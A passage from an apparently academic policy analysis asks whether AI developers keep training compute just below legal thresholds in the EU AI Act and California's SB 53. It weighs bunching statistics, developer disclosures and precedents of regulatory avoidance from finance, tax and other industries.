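where θ is the legal threshold, r is the riskiness of the firm's conduct and ε is a small margin. It separates bunching in the signal that regulators see from bunching in what firms actually do. Its hypothesis is that a more precise, machine-readable rule will increase the first, but will increase the second only if firms' search for advantage outweighs the effect of clearer measurement.

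Reported compute can bunch below the EU's threshold even if no developer has changed a training run, because the EU accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. For example, several developers with uncertain totals around 1.05 × 10^25 might all report 9.9 × 10^24. To find out whether they had actually used less compute, a regulator would need cloud records and original training plans as well as reported totals.

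There are also far fewer large AI models than banks. Suppose 40 models fall between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three should lie between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26. Six would be twice the expected number, but six or more would occur by chance about one time in twelve. A regulator would need a very large excess, or several years of data, before drawing a conclusion.

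The little public evidence counts against Anthropic bunching its training runs just below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports that Anthropic stated in its December paper on perplexity that many of its frontier models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. The company also clarified that this includes training after pre-training. A developer trimming its runs to avoid California's law would have no reason to go far below the threshold.

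At least one of its models may be far above it. *my picture of the present in ai*, another LessWrong discussion, estimates that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP to train. The estimate assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. It is a guess based on the computing power a leading company probably had, so it is much weaker evidence than a disclosed total.

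Timing is another possible test of whether developers are avoiding the threshold. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted on 2 March. SB 53 did not become law until that September, so it cannot explain why the model was below the threshold. The test is imperfect because the Biden executive order had used the same threshold until January 2025. Anthropic also expected its future models to be much bigger, yet most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Better training methods explain this at least as well as avoidance does.

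Internal documents would be more persuasive. In the tax case, the government had Liberty Global's 16 drafts of Project Soy, and in the swaps case it had Binance's advice to customers on hiding their location. No comparable document from an AI developer is public. The Commission might obtain one through its power to demand information, or an employee might disclose one, since SB 53 protects some whistleblowers.

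| Evidence that a rule caused the move | Finance and tax | AI, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching below a threshold | More banks than expected just below the Dodd-Frank lines | Too few published totals to test; Anthropic's statement points the other way |
| Change after a rule changes | Conduit growth resumed after the 2004 exemption | No known restructuring; one major model was below the line before SB 53 |
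| Difference between jurisdictions | Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits | More late releases in the EU than the UK, attributed mainly to data protection |
| Heaviest use by those with most to gain | Banks with the least equity used conduits most | No study |
| Internal documents | Drafts, messages and advice to customers | None public |

Without such evidence, writers on AI law often argue from other industries. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. They acknowledge that almost nobody has documented it under the AI Act, so they support many of their predictions with precedents. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition. Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 so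 that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck. Lancieri likewise draws on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing.

These cases make it reasonable to expect some avoidance of AI rules once compliance costs enough, but they cannot show that it has begun or how large it will be. The lack of evidence so far is not very reassuring, because the rules are new. Acharya and colleagues published their study of conduits 25 years after Basel I, whereas SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the European Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August.
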